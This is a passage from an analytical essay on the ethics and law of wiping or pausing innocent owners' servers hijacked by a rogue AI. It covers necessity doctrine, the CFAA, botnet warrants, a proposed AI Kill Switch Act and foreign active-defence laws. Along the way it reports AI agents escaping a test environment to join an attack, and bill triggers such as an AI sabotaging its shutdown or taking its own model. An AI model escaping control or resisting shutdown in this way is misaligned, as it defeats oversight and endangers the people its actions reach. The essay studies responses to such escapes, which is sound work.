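A strict ban on weighing losses is also hard to reconcile with a property case in Feinberg (1977), *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. A hiker caught in an unexpected mountain blizzard will die without shelter. The hiker breaks a window to get into a locked cabin and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks this is plainly justified, and it is hard to disagree without saying that the hiker should have died rather than damage the owner's property.

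The dispute over the car window broken to rescue a child is about whether an emergency suspends the owner's right or only justifies infringing it. Feinberg thinks the hiker in the cabin case infringes the right, because almost everyone agrees that the hiker owes the owner compensation, not just sympathy or charity. Himma seems to take both sides, writing first that the mother clearly infringes her neighbour's right and later that the most plausible explanation is that many rights don't extend to such situations.

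Feinberg's view fits the dental firm's case better. The firm's right still holds while the engineer acts against it, so she can't treat the records as if they belonged to nobody. She has to limit the damage, save what she can and explain her actions afterwards.

The comparison is also weaker because the cabin owner's loss is easier to compensate than the firm's. The cabin owner can buy more food and new chairs, so money can make up for nearly all of the loss. The firm can't buy back an order book that exists nowhere else. It would have to telephone its customers and ask what they ordered, and some might take the chance to order elsewhere.

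### Source of danger or bystander's property

The cabin is also a demanding test because the owner's furniture didn't endanger the hiker, who used a bystander's property to escape an unrelated danger. It seems easier to justify damaging a thing that is itself the source of danger. If a neighbour's tree is about to fall on a nursery, someone may cut it down. Taking the neighbour's chainsaw to cut down somebody else's tree needs a stronger justification, even if the saw is only scratched.

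One reason for this difference is that the person who takes the saw benefits from the neighbour's having owned one, while cutting down the dangerous tree leaves the nursery no better off than if the tree had never existed. Another is that the saw's owner has nothing to do with the danger, whereas the tree's owner can hardly ask others to suffer so that the tree can stand.

The dental firm's server is a source of danger, so this reasoning favours the engineer. Suppose a florist rents a share of the same physical computer, and the AI has never touched the florist's share. Cutting the power would take down the florist's website too. The florist's server isn't attacking anyone and the engineer doesn't need it for anything, so its failure is a side effect. She may still be right to accept it, but she has to count the florist's loss in full, and she should prefer a slightly slower method that spares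 the florist. For instance, if the host can move the florist to another computer in ten minutes, it should do so first unless the delay is dangerous.

Suppose the engineer could overwhelm the AI by flooding it with traffic, but she needs more computers than she has. An architect in another city has a powerful server that hasn't been hijacked and has a weak password. If the engineer takes it over for the night, she uses the architect's property as the hiker used the furniture. Nozick draws a similar line when he says that an aggressor's innocent child, tortured to make the parent stop, isn't a shield. The child isn't in the way, and is merely useful to the torturer.

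Taking over the architect's server is far less terrible than that, and it might harm the architect less than the wipe would harm the dental firm. It still needs a stronger justification. The AI may strike back at the server and destroy ten years of drawings, and the engineer would have drawn the architect into a fight that had nothing to do with him. She would also be breaking into a stranger's computer because it was useful, as the rogue AI did. The cabin case suggests that saving a life might justify even this if she had no other source of computing power. The fact that the architect's server was free and close at hand wouldn't be enough.

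The line between a machine that is a source of danger and one that belongs to a bystander is not always clear. A router that relays the AI's traffic is part of the attack, although thousands of others could replace it. A clean server with the same flaw as the hijacked ones could become dangerous, but so could nearly every computer. If the risk of infection were enough to make a machine a source of danger, almost no computer would count as a bystander's property.

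### What the owner would have to do

Suppose the director of the dental firm is awake, knows everything the engineer knows, and can stop the attack by wiping the server himself. If he would have a duty to do so, the engineer may have an answer to his complaint that she is sacrificing him for others. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros has argued that people may sometimes impose a harm on someone who would have had a duty to bear it anyway. The engineer would then be taking from the director only what he wasn't entitled to keep by letting the patients come to harm.

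The director would surely have to switch the server off if he lost nothing by doing so. Feinberg thinks people have a duty to save others from dying when they can do so without danger to themselves. He mentions danger but not expense, so the duty could apply even when the rescue costs money. The director also has a more specific reason to act, because his own server is doing the harm. If someone unties a man's dog and it attacks a child, the man has to call it off, even though he didn't let it loose.

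It is harder to say how much he would be obliged to lose. A Sunday offline is clearly not too much to save a patient's life, and most people would say the same of nine days of orders. If wiping the server would bankrupt the firm and put eight people out of work, some would say that he still has to do it, and others that doing it would be admirable but not required. He wouldn't have to give his life. The argument from duty stops being obvious somewhere between losing nine days of orders and losing the whole business, and no formula gives the exact point.

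The argument is strongest when each owner loses little. If a team resets 10,000 household routers, the total loss may be large, but each household faces only an evening's work and a few days of inconvenience. Each would have had a duty to accept that much to save a life. A plan that destroyed one family's livelihood might cause less total loss and still take more from that family than anyone has a duty to give.

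One objection is that even when someone has a duty, others may not always force him to do it. A man ought to thank the friend who drove him to hospital, but nobody may force him to. According to *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, Nozick seems to have understood rights as duties owed to the holder, which are not necessarily enforceable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he later went further and held that a society may compel people only to respect negative rights. A negative right is a claim that others not do something to you, such as hit you or take your things. On that view, the engineer may not make the director pay to rescue strangers.

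This objection is much stronger for the architect than for the director. The architect would be giving help, which the later Nozick would leave voluntary. The director would be stopping his own server from attacking patients, who have a negative right not to be attacked. If he knew about the attack and let it continue, he would come close to taking part in it. So even someone who thinks nobody may enforce charity could accept that others may enforce the duty to turn off a machine that is killing people.

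The director can't have failed in a duty he didn't know about, so nobody can blame him for the attack. But the engineer imposes the loss on him because the patients need the attack to stop, not to punish him, and his ignorance makes them no safer.

A more serious problem is that the owner might have met his duty with a smaller loss. If he had been awake, he could have logged in to the host's control panel, paused the server and kept his invoices. The engineer's wipe destroys nine days of orders, when his duty might have taken only a Sunday of his time. She can reply that only a wipe will work on this night, so the right question is what he would have to give up if a wipe were his only option too. That seems correct, but because he may be able to pause the server instead, she has a strong reason to keep ringing his phone until the last moment.

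### The conditions applied to the dental firm

Necessity requires that the danger be grave and imminent, that no milder means would avert it, that the harm prevented be far greater than the harm done, and that the person acting reasonably believe all of this. Most of these conditions have so far been assumed in the engineer's case, and each depends on details of that Saturday night.

Whether the danger is grave depends on what the AI is doing in the hospital's network. If it is preventing doctors from seeing which drugs intensive care patients have had, somebody may die. But nobody should lose nine days of orders to stop an AI that is only slowing down the system that sends out appointment letters.

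The danger is near enough if waiting for a gentler remedy would let the harm happen, even if the harm is days away. An example is an AI that has started something that will kill patients on Wednesday, when only a wipe tonight can stop it. If the AI's copies on the server are dormant, the engineer can usually cut them off and wait for the staff to arrive on Monday. Lin describes a wider approach, which treats hijacked computers like people with a contagious disease. Health authorities may isolate a carrier who hasn't yet infected anyone, and by analogy someone might act against every infected machine, including those that aren't attacking anyone. The comparison supports isolation better than destruction, because people in quarantine are eventually released.

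The search for milder means has to include steps the hospital could take itself, such as disconnecting its network for the night and using paper charts. That would burden the victim, which seems unfair, but the firm is innocent too. If working on paper would harm the hospital much less than a wipe would harm the firm, the hospital should accept it. But it needn't close its emergency department and send ambulances across the city to save a dental supplier's order book. Likewise, the mother whose house is under attack doesn't have to let it burn down to avoid stepping on a neighbour's land.

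If patients may die, the harm prevented is far greater than the firm's loss of nine days of orders, a missed payroll and a few angry customers. If the attack threatens only money, the answer may change. Suppose the attack will cost the hospital $80,000 and the wipe will cost the firm $60,000. The wipe would save $20,000 overall, but that isn't enough to justify it. The firm didn't agree to insure the hospital, and people who estimate losses in a hurry tend to misjudge the other side's losses. Requiring the benefit to be far greater than the harm leaves room for such mistakes.

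Reasonable belief is the most difficult condition for the engineer to meet, because she can be fairly sure of each step but much less sure of the whole. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the AI is on this server, 90 percent sure that nothing gentler would work in time, and 80 percent sure that a wipe would end the attack. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all three are correct is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 percent. About one time in three, the firm would lose its records for nothing. That risk could be acceptable to save lives, but not to save the hospital some money. In estimating the chance that the AI is on this server, she must also account for false alarms, which can outnumber correct ones even when the test is good.

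If the attack is about to kill patients and these figures are accurate, the engineer may wipe the server. If she safely has time, she should first call the host again, because the host could pause the server instead.

### The objection from speculative catastrophe

Some people fear that a rogue AI could kill everyone. If a large enough harm can justify infringing a right, this fear might seem to justify anything. Suppose someone claims that a copy of an AI on the firm's server has a one-in-a-billion chance of wiping out humanity. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to eight expected deaths. Eight lives are worth far more than an order book, so by this arithmetic anyone would be justified in erasing the server. They would also be justified in erasing the florist's server, a school's or a hospital's, since nobody can prove that the chance is zero for any of them.

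Himma's requirement of adequate reason is a good reply to this. He illustrates it with Paul Hill, who murdered an abortion doctor and claimed to be defending unborn children. Hill may have believed this, but his justification rested on a claim that reasonable people sharply dispute, and Himma says he needed much more than his own conviction. Someone who says "one in a billion" has usually just picked a number small enough to sound modest, with no evidence that distinguishes it from one in a trillion. At one in a trillion, the expected deaths would be less than a hundredth of one.

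There is also some tiny chance that the wipe will provoke the AI into doing something worse, or destroy the only log that shows where the dangerous copy is. If unsupported one-in-a-billion chances counted, they would count against the wipe as well as for it, and the engineer would have no guidance. She needs some evidence about this server, such as files, traffic or behaviour that would be unlikely if no AI were there.

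However, some small probabilities should be taken seriously. When someone finds an unattended suitcase at a station, the police may clear the surrounding shops even though nearly all such suitcases contain clothes and the shopkeepers lose an hour's trade. Clearing the shops is reasonable because there is a definite object to worry about and the shopkeepers can reopen afterwards. The same evidence wouldn't justify destroying the shops.

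For hijacked machines, weak evidence of a terrible danger can therefore justify a short block or a pause, but not a wipe. Strong evidence can justify more. The other conditions still apply, however large the imagined catastrophe. If the catastrophe is months away, there is time to call the owner. If a pause would prevent it, a wipe is unnecessary. And if the AI has thousands of other copies, wiping one server may hardly change the chance of a catastrophe.

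Someone who thinks that an escaped AI would soon become impossible to stop will still disagree, because on that view the evidence will always be weak while there is time to act, and waiting for strong evidence means losing. That claim needs its own support. Even with support, it is mainly an argument for pausing machines early and on a large scale. It would justify wiping them only if pausing didn't work, since otherwise anyone who was frightened enough would have permission to destroy whatever they liked.

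### Careless owners

The dental firm may have ignored a security update for six months. *The Rhetoric of Opposition to Self-Help*, a post on Eugene Volokh's law blog, asks whether an owner's negligence should affect what others may do to a hijacked computer, and leaves the question open. Lin sets out the case that it should. Malware is a well-known risk, so the owners of hijacked computers may not be truly innocent, just as people tend to hold someone who left a door unlocked partly responsible for a burglary. He also suggests that people who do business online accept a risk, like settlers who build on a lawless frontier.

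Lin sees that this is hard to reconcile with his other arguments, which warn against blaming victims, and he leaves the question open. The comparison with the frontier is also weaker than it seems, because a settler may have accepted the risk that bandits would burn down his barn without agreeing to let his neighbours burn it down whenever bandits are hiding inside.

People can lose a right through carelessness. Feinberg explains that a person forfeits a right by losing it through some fault or error, without choosing to give it up. But missing an update seems too small a fault for an owner to forfeit a server full of records. Millions of people miss updates, and most of them never harm anyone. Similarly, if a thief takes a car that its owner foolishly left unlocked, nobody may crush the car when taking the keys would be enough to stop the thief.

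Running an old version of a program isn't always careless. The US Navy's computers still lacked the patch when Welchia arrived because its staff had been testing it. The maker of an old router may have stopped issuing updates without telling anyone. The AI may have used a flaw that nobody knew about, in which case the firm could have installed every update and still lost control of the server. On Saturday night the engineer can rarely tell which of these happened, so she shouldn't justify the wipe by assuming the firm was negligent.

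Carelessness seems to weaken an owner's claim somewhat. If the director had ignored three warnings that criminals were using his server, he would have helped to create the danger and would have to bear a larger loss to end it than a careful owner would. If the engineer could stop the attack by disabling either of two machines, with equal harm, she should choose the one whose owner had ignored the warnings. An owner's negligence may also reduce what anyone owes him afterwards.

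The director's carelessness doesn't remove the other conditions. The engineer still has to look for a milder method and avoid destroying more than she must, because his carelessness doesn't make harmless files, such as his invoices, any more dangerous. The dental firm was using its server every day, and the server worked perfectly well apart from the AI. The case therefore doesn't fit an argument Lin mentions, that damaging hijacked computers may do no real harm because nobody should be using them anyway.

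## Who may act without the owner's consent

Even if necessity morally justifies wiping the dental firm's server, the engineer could be sued or criminally charged for it. Whether an action is legal depends heavily on who takes it. The host's contract lets it pause the server, but the engineer would probably commit a crime by breaking in to pause it. Every row of the table except the last describes US law.

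| Who acts | What gives authority | What limits it | What the owner can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host | Its contract with the owner | The contract's terms and privacy law | Whether the contract allowed the act |
| A private defender | Consent, a court order or, in a civil suit, necessity | Computer crime law, which has no exception for defenders | The act itself, in a civil suit |
| The AI's developer | Control of its own servers and accounts | It may not enter anyone else's | The same as for a private defender |
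| Police with a warrant | A judge's approval | The warrant and the Constitution | The warrant and how officers carried it out, usually afterwards |
| A foreign state | Its own law and, in an emergency, necessity between states | The sovereignty of the country where the machine stands | Little directly, though the owner's government can complain |

### The host

The host's contract probably lets it suspend the dental firm's account, but may not let it erase the firm's data. If the host reserved only the right to cut the connection and wipes the disk anyway, the firm can sue for breach of contract.

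Privacy law limits what the host may do with the files. Under the US Stored Communications Act, a company that stores data for the public may give the contents to public authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The Act has no comparable exception for private engineers. The host can therefore pause the server when the engineer reports the attack, but it should give any copies of the firm's files to the police, not to her.

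Police can't avoid needing a warrant by having the host search the files for them. If police direct the host, courts may treat it as their agent and apply the limits on police searches to the host's search.

### Necessity in a civil suit

The engineer has no contract with the firm. If the firm sues her, her best defence is necessity, which American courts have long recognised in tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass.

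The standard case is Ploof v. Putnam, which the Supreme Court of Vermont decided in 1908. Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a sudden storm forced him to tie his boat to Putnam's dock. Putnam's servant untied the boat, and the storm drove it ashore and destroyed it, injuring the family. The court held that Ploof could sue. If the storm had left him no other choice, he was entitled to use the dock without permission, and the servant was wrong to untie the boat.

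If the same reasoning applies to servers, a director who knows about the hospital and still locks the engineer out might be liable to the patients. Putnam also objected that Ploof hadn't ruled out tying the boat to something other than the dock. The court left that question to the evidence at trial. The engineer would likewise have to show at trial that no gentler method was available.

Ploof only tied a rope to a dock, whereas the engineer destroys records. Mouse's Case (1608), an English decision that the Vermont court cited, is closer to the engineer's situation. A storm threatened to sink a barge carrying 47 passengers, and one of them threw another's casket overboard to lighten the barge. The judges held that he had acted lawfully because lives were at stake. The casket's owner was as innocent as the dental firm, and his loss was just as permanent.

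The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, has two sections on interfering with other people's goods in an emergency. Section 262, on public necessity, permits someone to take, damage or destroy another's goods if this is, or is reasonably believed to be, necessary to avoid a public disaster. Section 263, on private necessity, applies when the act is, or is reasonably believed to be, both reasonable and necessary to protect a particular person or particular property from serious harm. Disabling machines to stop an AI from attacking one hospital probably falls under section 263, while disabling them to stop an AI from shutting down a whole region's emergency services would fall under section 262. Which section applies affects who bears the loss, as in Surocco and Vincent.

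Section 263 doesn't apply if the person acting knows that whoever she is trying to help doesn't want her to act. The director's refusal therefore removes the defence if the engineer deletes the AI to help the dental firm, but not if she wipes the server to help the patients.

Both sections concern goods, but the firm's main loss is data. New York's highest court held in Thyroff v. Nationwide (2007) that a person can wrongfully take over electronic records as well as paper ones, but not every state has gone that far. A court that treats the firm's records as goods when the firm sues should also do so when the engineer pleads necessity.

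### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Necessity is a much less reliable defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. According to Mondaq (2026), the Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It is also a crime to knowingly send code and thereby intentionally cause damage. Nearly every computer on the internet counts as protected, and damage includes any impairment of the availability or integrity of data.

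The engineer's wipe fits this description closely. She knowingly sends a command, she means it to erase the firm's records, and nobody has authorised her to send it. If she reads invoices while looking for copies of the AI, she may also be obtaining information. She can commit either offence even if her motive is good. The Act makes an exception for the lawfully authorised work of police and intelligence agencies, but not for private defenders.

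Mondaq cites Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021), which should worry anyone planning a helpful remote repair. Porsche had sent out a software update that unintentionally damaged a vehicle's system. A federal court held that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA, so the claim could go ahead, though the court did not find Porsche liable. An engineer who disables a hijacked machine may be in a weaker position than Porsche, because the machine belongs to a stranger rather than a customer.

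Using an AI agent for the repair could attract more attention from prosecutors. A June 2026 executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally.

The director's consent helps the engineer a great deal, but it may not be enough if the host objects. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes a dispute in which customers gave their Amazon passwords to a browser made by the AI company Perplexity so that it could shop for them. Amazon told Perplexity to stop. A court granted an injunction, finding that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims because access could be unauthorised despite the customers' consent. The injunction is on hold while Perplexity appeals. If the court's reasoning is upheld, an engineer with the director's password would still have to take seriously a host's demand that she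 stay out of its systems.

The engineer could also plead necessity if prosecutors charged her. The CFAA doesn't mention such a defence, and in United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative (2001) the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognise one that Congress hasn't provided. Courts that do allow it generally require that the defendant had no lawful alternative, so her defence would depend heavily on whether she had called the police.

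The firm can also sue under the CFAA if it meets one of several thresholds, most commonly a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Recovering nine days of orders could easily cost that much.

Some members of Congress have tried to give defenders more freedom. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims of hacking enter other computers for certain purposes, such as identifying the attacker. The bill never passed, and it wouldn't have protected the engineer because it didn't allow victims to destroy someone else's information.

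Prosecutors may well decide not to charge someone who saved patients' lives, but the engineer can't count on that on Saturday night. A defender with more time can ask a civil court for an order first, as Microsoft did before it took over No-IP's domains. The judge can then ask who else will be affected, though nobody gave the judge in the No-IP case an accurate answer.

### The AI's developer

The developer can stop its model on its own servers and cancel its users' access without asking the owners of hijacked machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI changed its procedure after the Hugging Face attack. An AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour by an agent, and they must pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before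 the break-in.

If a copy of the model runs on the dental firm's server, however, the developer has no more right than the engineer to break in. It may own the copyright in the model, but that doesn't entitle it to enter any machine that holds a copy. Under section 198 of the Restatement of Torts, if a flood carries a man's boat into a neighbour's field, he may go in and fetch it unless it got there through his own negligence. By analogy, a developer that lost its model through a careless test would have a weak claim to enter the server and retrieve it.

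The developer can be more useful as an adviser to the host or the police, who have better authority to act. It can tell them what the model's files look like, how much memory the files need and perhaps which instructions the model still obeys.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Some members of Congress want the government to have the power to order developers to shut down their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports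 that Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, also supports a kill-switch requirement and hopes for action by then.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to remain able to stop the model, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do these things after an incident such as an AI sabotaging its own shutdown, getting hold of its own model without authorisation, or unintentionally killing at least ten people.

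The bill doesn't authorize anyone to enter hardware the developer doesn't own. The Secretary's orders go only to the developer, which has to carry them out itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the department wouldn't get direct access even to the developer's own servers. An order to "shut down such technology" could arguably extend to an escaped copy, but the bill wouldn't make the dental firm or its host cooperate, and it wouldn't exempt the developer from the CFAA if it broke in. The developer could do little more than stop its own servers and warn the host.

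The bill could cover a very large cloud company that sells access to a covered model, and an order could then reach machines in its data centres. The dental firm's host is far too small to be covered. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a lawyer at Reed Smith likewise reads the bill as covering the leading developers and the first companies to build on their models, not everyday users.

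The bill could still affect innocent owners through their accounts. If an intruder uses a design studio's stolen key to run a covered model, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the studio's account. The developer would have to notify the studio as far as practicable. Only the developer could challenge the order, and it would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it.

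The $100 million threshold would also leave out many of the models most likely to run on hijacked machines, since a model small enough to run on a set of television boxes probably cost far less to train. The bill might not have applied to the July attack either, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and OpenAI's agents began inside a test. One could argue that the test ended when they left the controlled environment, but a company facing fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order would surely argue that it hadn't.

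Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against intrusions. He is probably right about an AI that has already copied itself elsewhere. But an early order could stop an attack by agents like those in July, whose models stayed on the developer's servers, without touching anyone else's machine.

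Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Whoever controlled the authorisations could stop a hijacked machine without breaking into it, by withholding authorisation from its chips. The machine's owner would also lose the use of those chips, so someone would have to decide when that was fair and how the owner could appeal.

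### Police with a warrant

US police can ask a judge for a warrant to enter hijacked machines remotely. Rule 41 of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* governs these warrants. Under an old limit in the rule, a judge could approve searches only within her own district, with a few exceptions. This limit became important in the FBI's botnet operations because a botnet can have machines in all 94 federal districts.

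The Justice Department asked for a change to Rule 41 in 2013. That year a Texas judge, Stephen Smith, refused to let the government search a computer whose location it didn't know. Thompson (2016), in *Digital Searches and Seizures*, explains that Smith found the request outside Rule 41 and too vague about how investigators would find the machine, and that he warned they might search an innocent person's computer. King & Spalding report that a new version of the rule took effect on December 1, 2016. One part covers computers whose users have hidden their location. The other part, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), was written for botnets.

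Under that part, a judge can approve remote searches of machines in many districts with a single warrant if:

1. there is probable cause to believe that the machines hold evidence of a crime or property used to commit one
2. activities related to the crime may have occurred in the judge's district
3. the police are investigating a violation of section 1030(a)(5) of the CFAA, which covers damage to computers
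4. the machines are protected computers that have suffered damage without authorisation
5. the machines are in five or more districts.

The Fourth Amendment also requires the warrant to describe specifically what officers will search and seize. If the police know where the dental firm's server is, they don't need the botnet provision, because a judge in that district can issue an ordinary warrant. If patients are in immediate danger and there is no time to reach a judge, police may be able to act without a warrant, but only to deal with the emergency.

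The *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* require officers who search remotely to make "reasonable efforts" to serve a copy of the warrant and a receipt on the person whose property they searched or the person who possessed the information they took. This works for a laptop, where these are usually the same person. When a firm rents a server, the hardware belongs to the host and the records belong to the firm, so officers could read the rule as letting them notify only the host. They should notify the firm as well, because only its staff can tell which files are missing. Judges can let officers delay the notice, commonly for up to 30 days.

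### Using a search warrant for repair

The rule lets officers search storage media and "seize or copy" information, which is not the same as repairing a machine. The FBI could describe its 2021 deletion of web shells from Exchange servers as a seizure because it copied each shell as evidence and removed a tool that criminals were using.

That description is harder to apply to the operation reported in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*. In January 2024 the FBI entered hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence was using for espionage. It copied and deleted stolen and malicious files, which resembles a seizure. But it also changed the routers' firewall settings to block remote management until the owners could secure them. That change fits the words of the rule least well because it took nothing from the routers,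 though it was probably the most useful thing the FBI did for the owners.

The 2016 change doesn't settle the matter. Coppage quotes the rule's drafting committee as saying it was leaving constitutional questions to the courts, and supporters insisted that the change only affected which judge could hear an application. That makes the change hard to read as permission to repair. Critics also objected to how the change was made. According to Thompson, some advocacy groups wanted Congress to debate the powers openly, and Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ted Poe introduced bills to block the change.

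Courts have had little chance to answer the objection, because a judge normally hears a warrant application without the owner present, and an owner whose router works better afterwards has no reason to sue. An owner who does object can ask a court to return what officers took, under Rule 41(g), or challenge the warrant in a civil suit, but neither remedy restores data that the police erased, such as an order book.

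Wiping the dental firm's server would be much harder to justify under the rule than changing a firewall. The invoices aren't evidence or a tool of the crime, and erasing them doesn't count as seizing or copying them. Officers could copy the disk and disconnect the machine under an ordinary warrant, and the firm would then at least know who had its records.

An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, suits the repair of hijacked machines better than a search warrant does, because its purpose is to end a wrong. The Justice Department used an injunction in the 2011 Coreflood case, when it sued the botnet's unidentified operators and got a court's permission to run the substitute server. But a lawsuit needs a defendant, which may be a problem if the intruder is a rogue AI.

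### When no guilty human is behind the intruder

The botnet provision also applies only when the police are investigating a crime under section 1030(a)(5). A server that a rogue AI has altered has been damaged without authorisation, but only a person can violate that section.

Doubt about whether a person is behind a break-in will rarely stop investigators in the first hours, because people have been responsible for nearly every break-in so far. Probable cause doesn't require proof of who did it, and an investigation can be genuine even if it finds no culprit. A judge could reasonably issue a warrant even if an engineer says the intruder is an AI, because someone may have told it to attack.

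The warrant becomes harder to justify as the police learn more. Alston & Bird sort cases by what the humans intended. If a user tells an agent to hack, the user is guilty in the ordinary way. If he gives vague orders to an agent he knows can hack, a court may ask whether the break-in was foreseeable and whether he deliberately avoided finding out. Criminal intent is much harder to prove if the agent does something nobody expected or authorised. A case involving a truly rogue AI is most likely to fall into this last group.

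Someone who deliberately releases a program can still be guilty of what it does on its own. Mondaq points to United States v. Morris (1991), in which a court upheld a conviction over a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. Mondaq also suggests that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off could amount to recklessness under section 1030(a)(5)(B). But that provision covers reckless damage only if the person accessed the computer intentionally, and a developer whose AI escaped through a badly configured test may never have intended to access anyone's server.

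No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI causes the intrusion. Until one does, the police have the weakest basis for a botnet warrant when the AI is most clearly rogue, for instance because the developer's logs show that nobody told it to leave. Congress could close the gap by letting judges authorise the same measures whenever an intruder has damaged the machines and threatens serious harm, whether or not anyone is guilty. It would then have to decide openly how much repair to allow.

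### Japan's law and Germany's plans

Japan's active cyber defence law depends more on preventing harm than on finding a culprit. Parliament enacted it on May 16, 2025, and it takes full effect by 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law*. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025) sets out the main police power. When the police detect a suspected cyberattack and must act at once to prevent serious harm, specially designated officers may enter compromised systems, identify malware and neutralise it. They need prior approval from an independent commission, but in an emergency they may notify it afterwards instead. If the system is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister.

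These conditions fit the dental firm's case well because they concern the danger, not the intruder's state of mind. Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, has a separate power against sophisticated attacks by foreign entities on government systems or critical infrastructure, but that power would be harder to use against an AI that acts for nobody.

The law is less reassuring for innocent owners. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* explains that the authorities will identify threats from internet addresses and traffic patterns rather than the content of messages. This protects privacy, but a shop with a busy chatbot can also have traffic that looks suspicious. The commission provides an independent check, but an owner who could explain the traffic may not hear about the operation until it is over.

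Since 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has been able to order large telecommunications providers to redirect a botnet's traffic, or to send infected devices a command that removes a particular piece of malware. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to expand active cyber defence within constitutional limits. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt wants federal authorities to have the broader power to disrupt attackers' systems, including those abroad.

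Germany's constitution may restrict these plans considerably. Averting danger is mainly the job of the states, so giving a federal agency a general power to do it might require a constitutional amendment. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court also recognised a basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems. The case concerned secret searches, which the court allowed only on specific evidence of danger to something like life or liberty, and normally only with a judge's approval. An attack that endangered hospital patients could meet that standard, but a router sending spam would not.

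Under German police law, the owner of a dangerous thing must normally put up with police measures against it, even without being at fault. Many police statutes make an exception when someone else controls the thing against the owner's will, as when a thief drives a stolen car. The dental firm's server is hard to classify because the AI uses it without permission while the firm still takes orders on it. If the firm counts as an uninvolved person, the police may act against it only under much stricter conditions.

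### A machine in an uninvolved country

Suppose US officials in Washington want to wipe a server in Portugal. A US warrant or statute doesn't give them authority under Portuguese law, and the operation may breach Portugal's sovereignty, though governments disagree about this. France holds that entering computers on its territory can violate its sovereignty, while the United Kingdom has denied that there is a separate rule of sovereignty for such operations. Under international law, the United States needs an excuse only if the operation is a breach, and it may then plead necessity.

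Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, allows a state to plead necessity only if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger or if the obligation it broke rules out the plea.

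The commission's commentary gives an example that resembles a hijacked machine. In 1967 the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground outside British waters and leaked oil towards the coast. The British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and said it did so only after everything else had failed. No state protested. As with a hijacked machine, the ship was the source of the danger. But bombing a wreck cost its owner far less than bombing a working tanker would have, whereas the dental firm's server is still in daily use.

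"The only way" is a strict test. The commentary excludes the plea if a lawful method was available, even a slower or more expensive one. If the Portuguese police could get the hosting company to pause the server within an hour, the United States can't wipe it just because contacting Portugal is inconvenient. Losing one firm's records would hardly impair an essential interest of Portugal's, but disabling a Portuguese hospital with the same command would.

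The rule about contributing to the danger could matter a great deal for rogue AI. If a US government agency had lost control of the AI, the United States probably could not plead necessity. If a private American company had lost control of it, the answer would be less clear, since a state isn't automatically responsible for what its companies do. Portugal might argue that the United States had contributed by allowing dangerous tests without proper supervision. The commentary requires a substantial contribution, so the argument would depend on what US officials knew and failed to do.

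Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 requires the state to respect the obligation again once the emergency is over, and it leaves open whether the state owes compensation for material loss. The firm can't easily sue the United States in a Portuguese court, because states generally have immunity there for official acts, so it would usually have to persuade its own government to raise the claim.

Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) makes a stronger objection to Japan's law, warning that neutralising a server in another country could amount to a pre-emptive act of war. This seems exaggerated if the operation is only a brief pause that damages nothing. But a government that finds a foreign military inside its country's servers may not know that the target is an AI, or that the operation will go no further. Warning that government,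 even a few minutes beforehand, would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, and it might then consent to the operation.

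## Who pays for the damage

Even if the engineer was right to wipe the dental firm's server, the firm still lost nine days of orders. It bears that loss unless a rule shifts it to someone else, such as the engineer, the hospital, the public or the developer who lost control of the AI.

### Why a justified act can leave a debt

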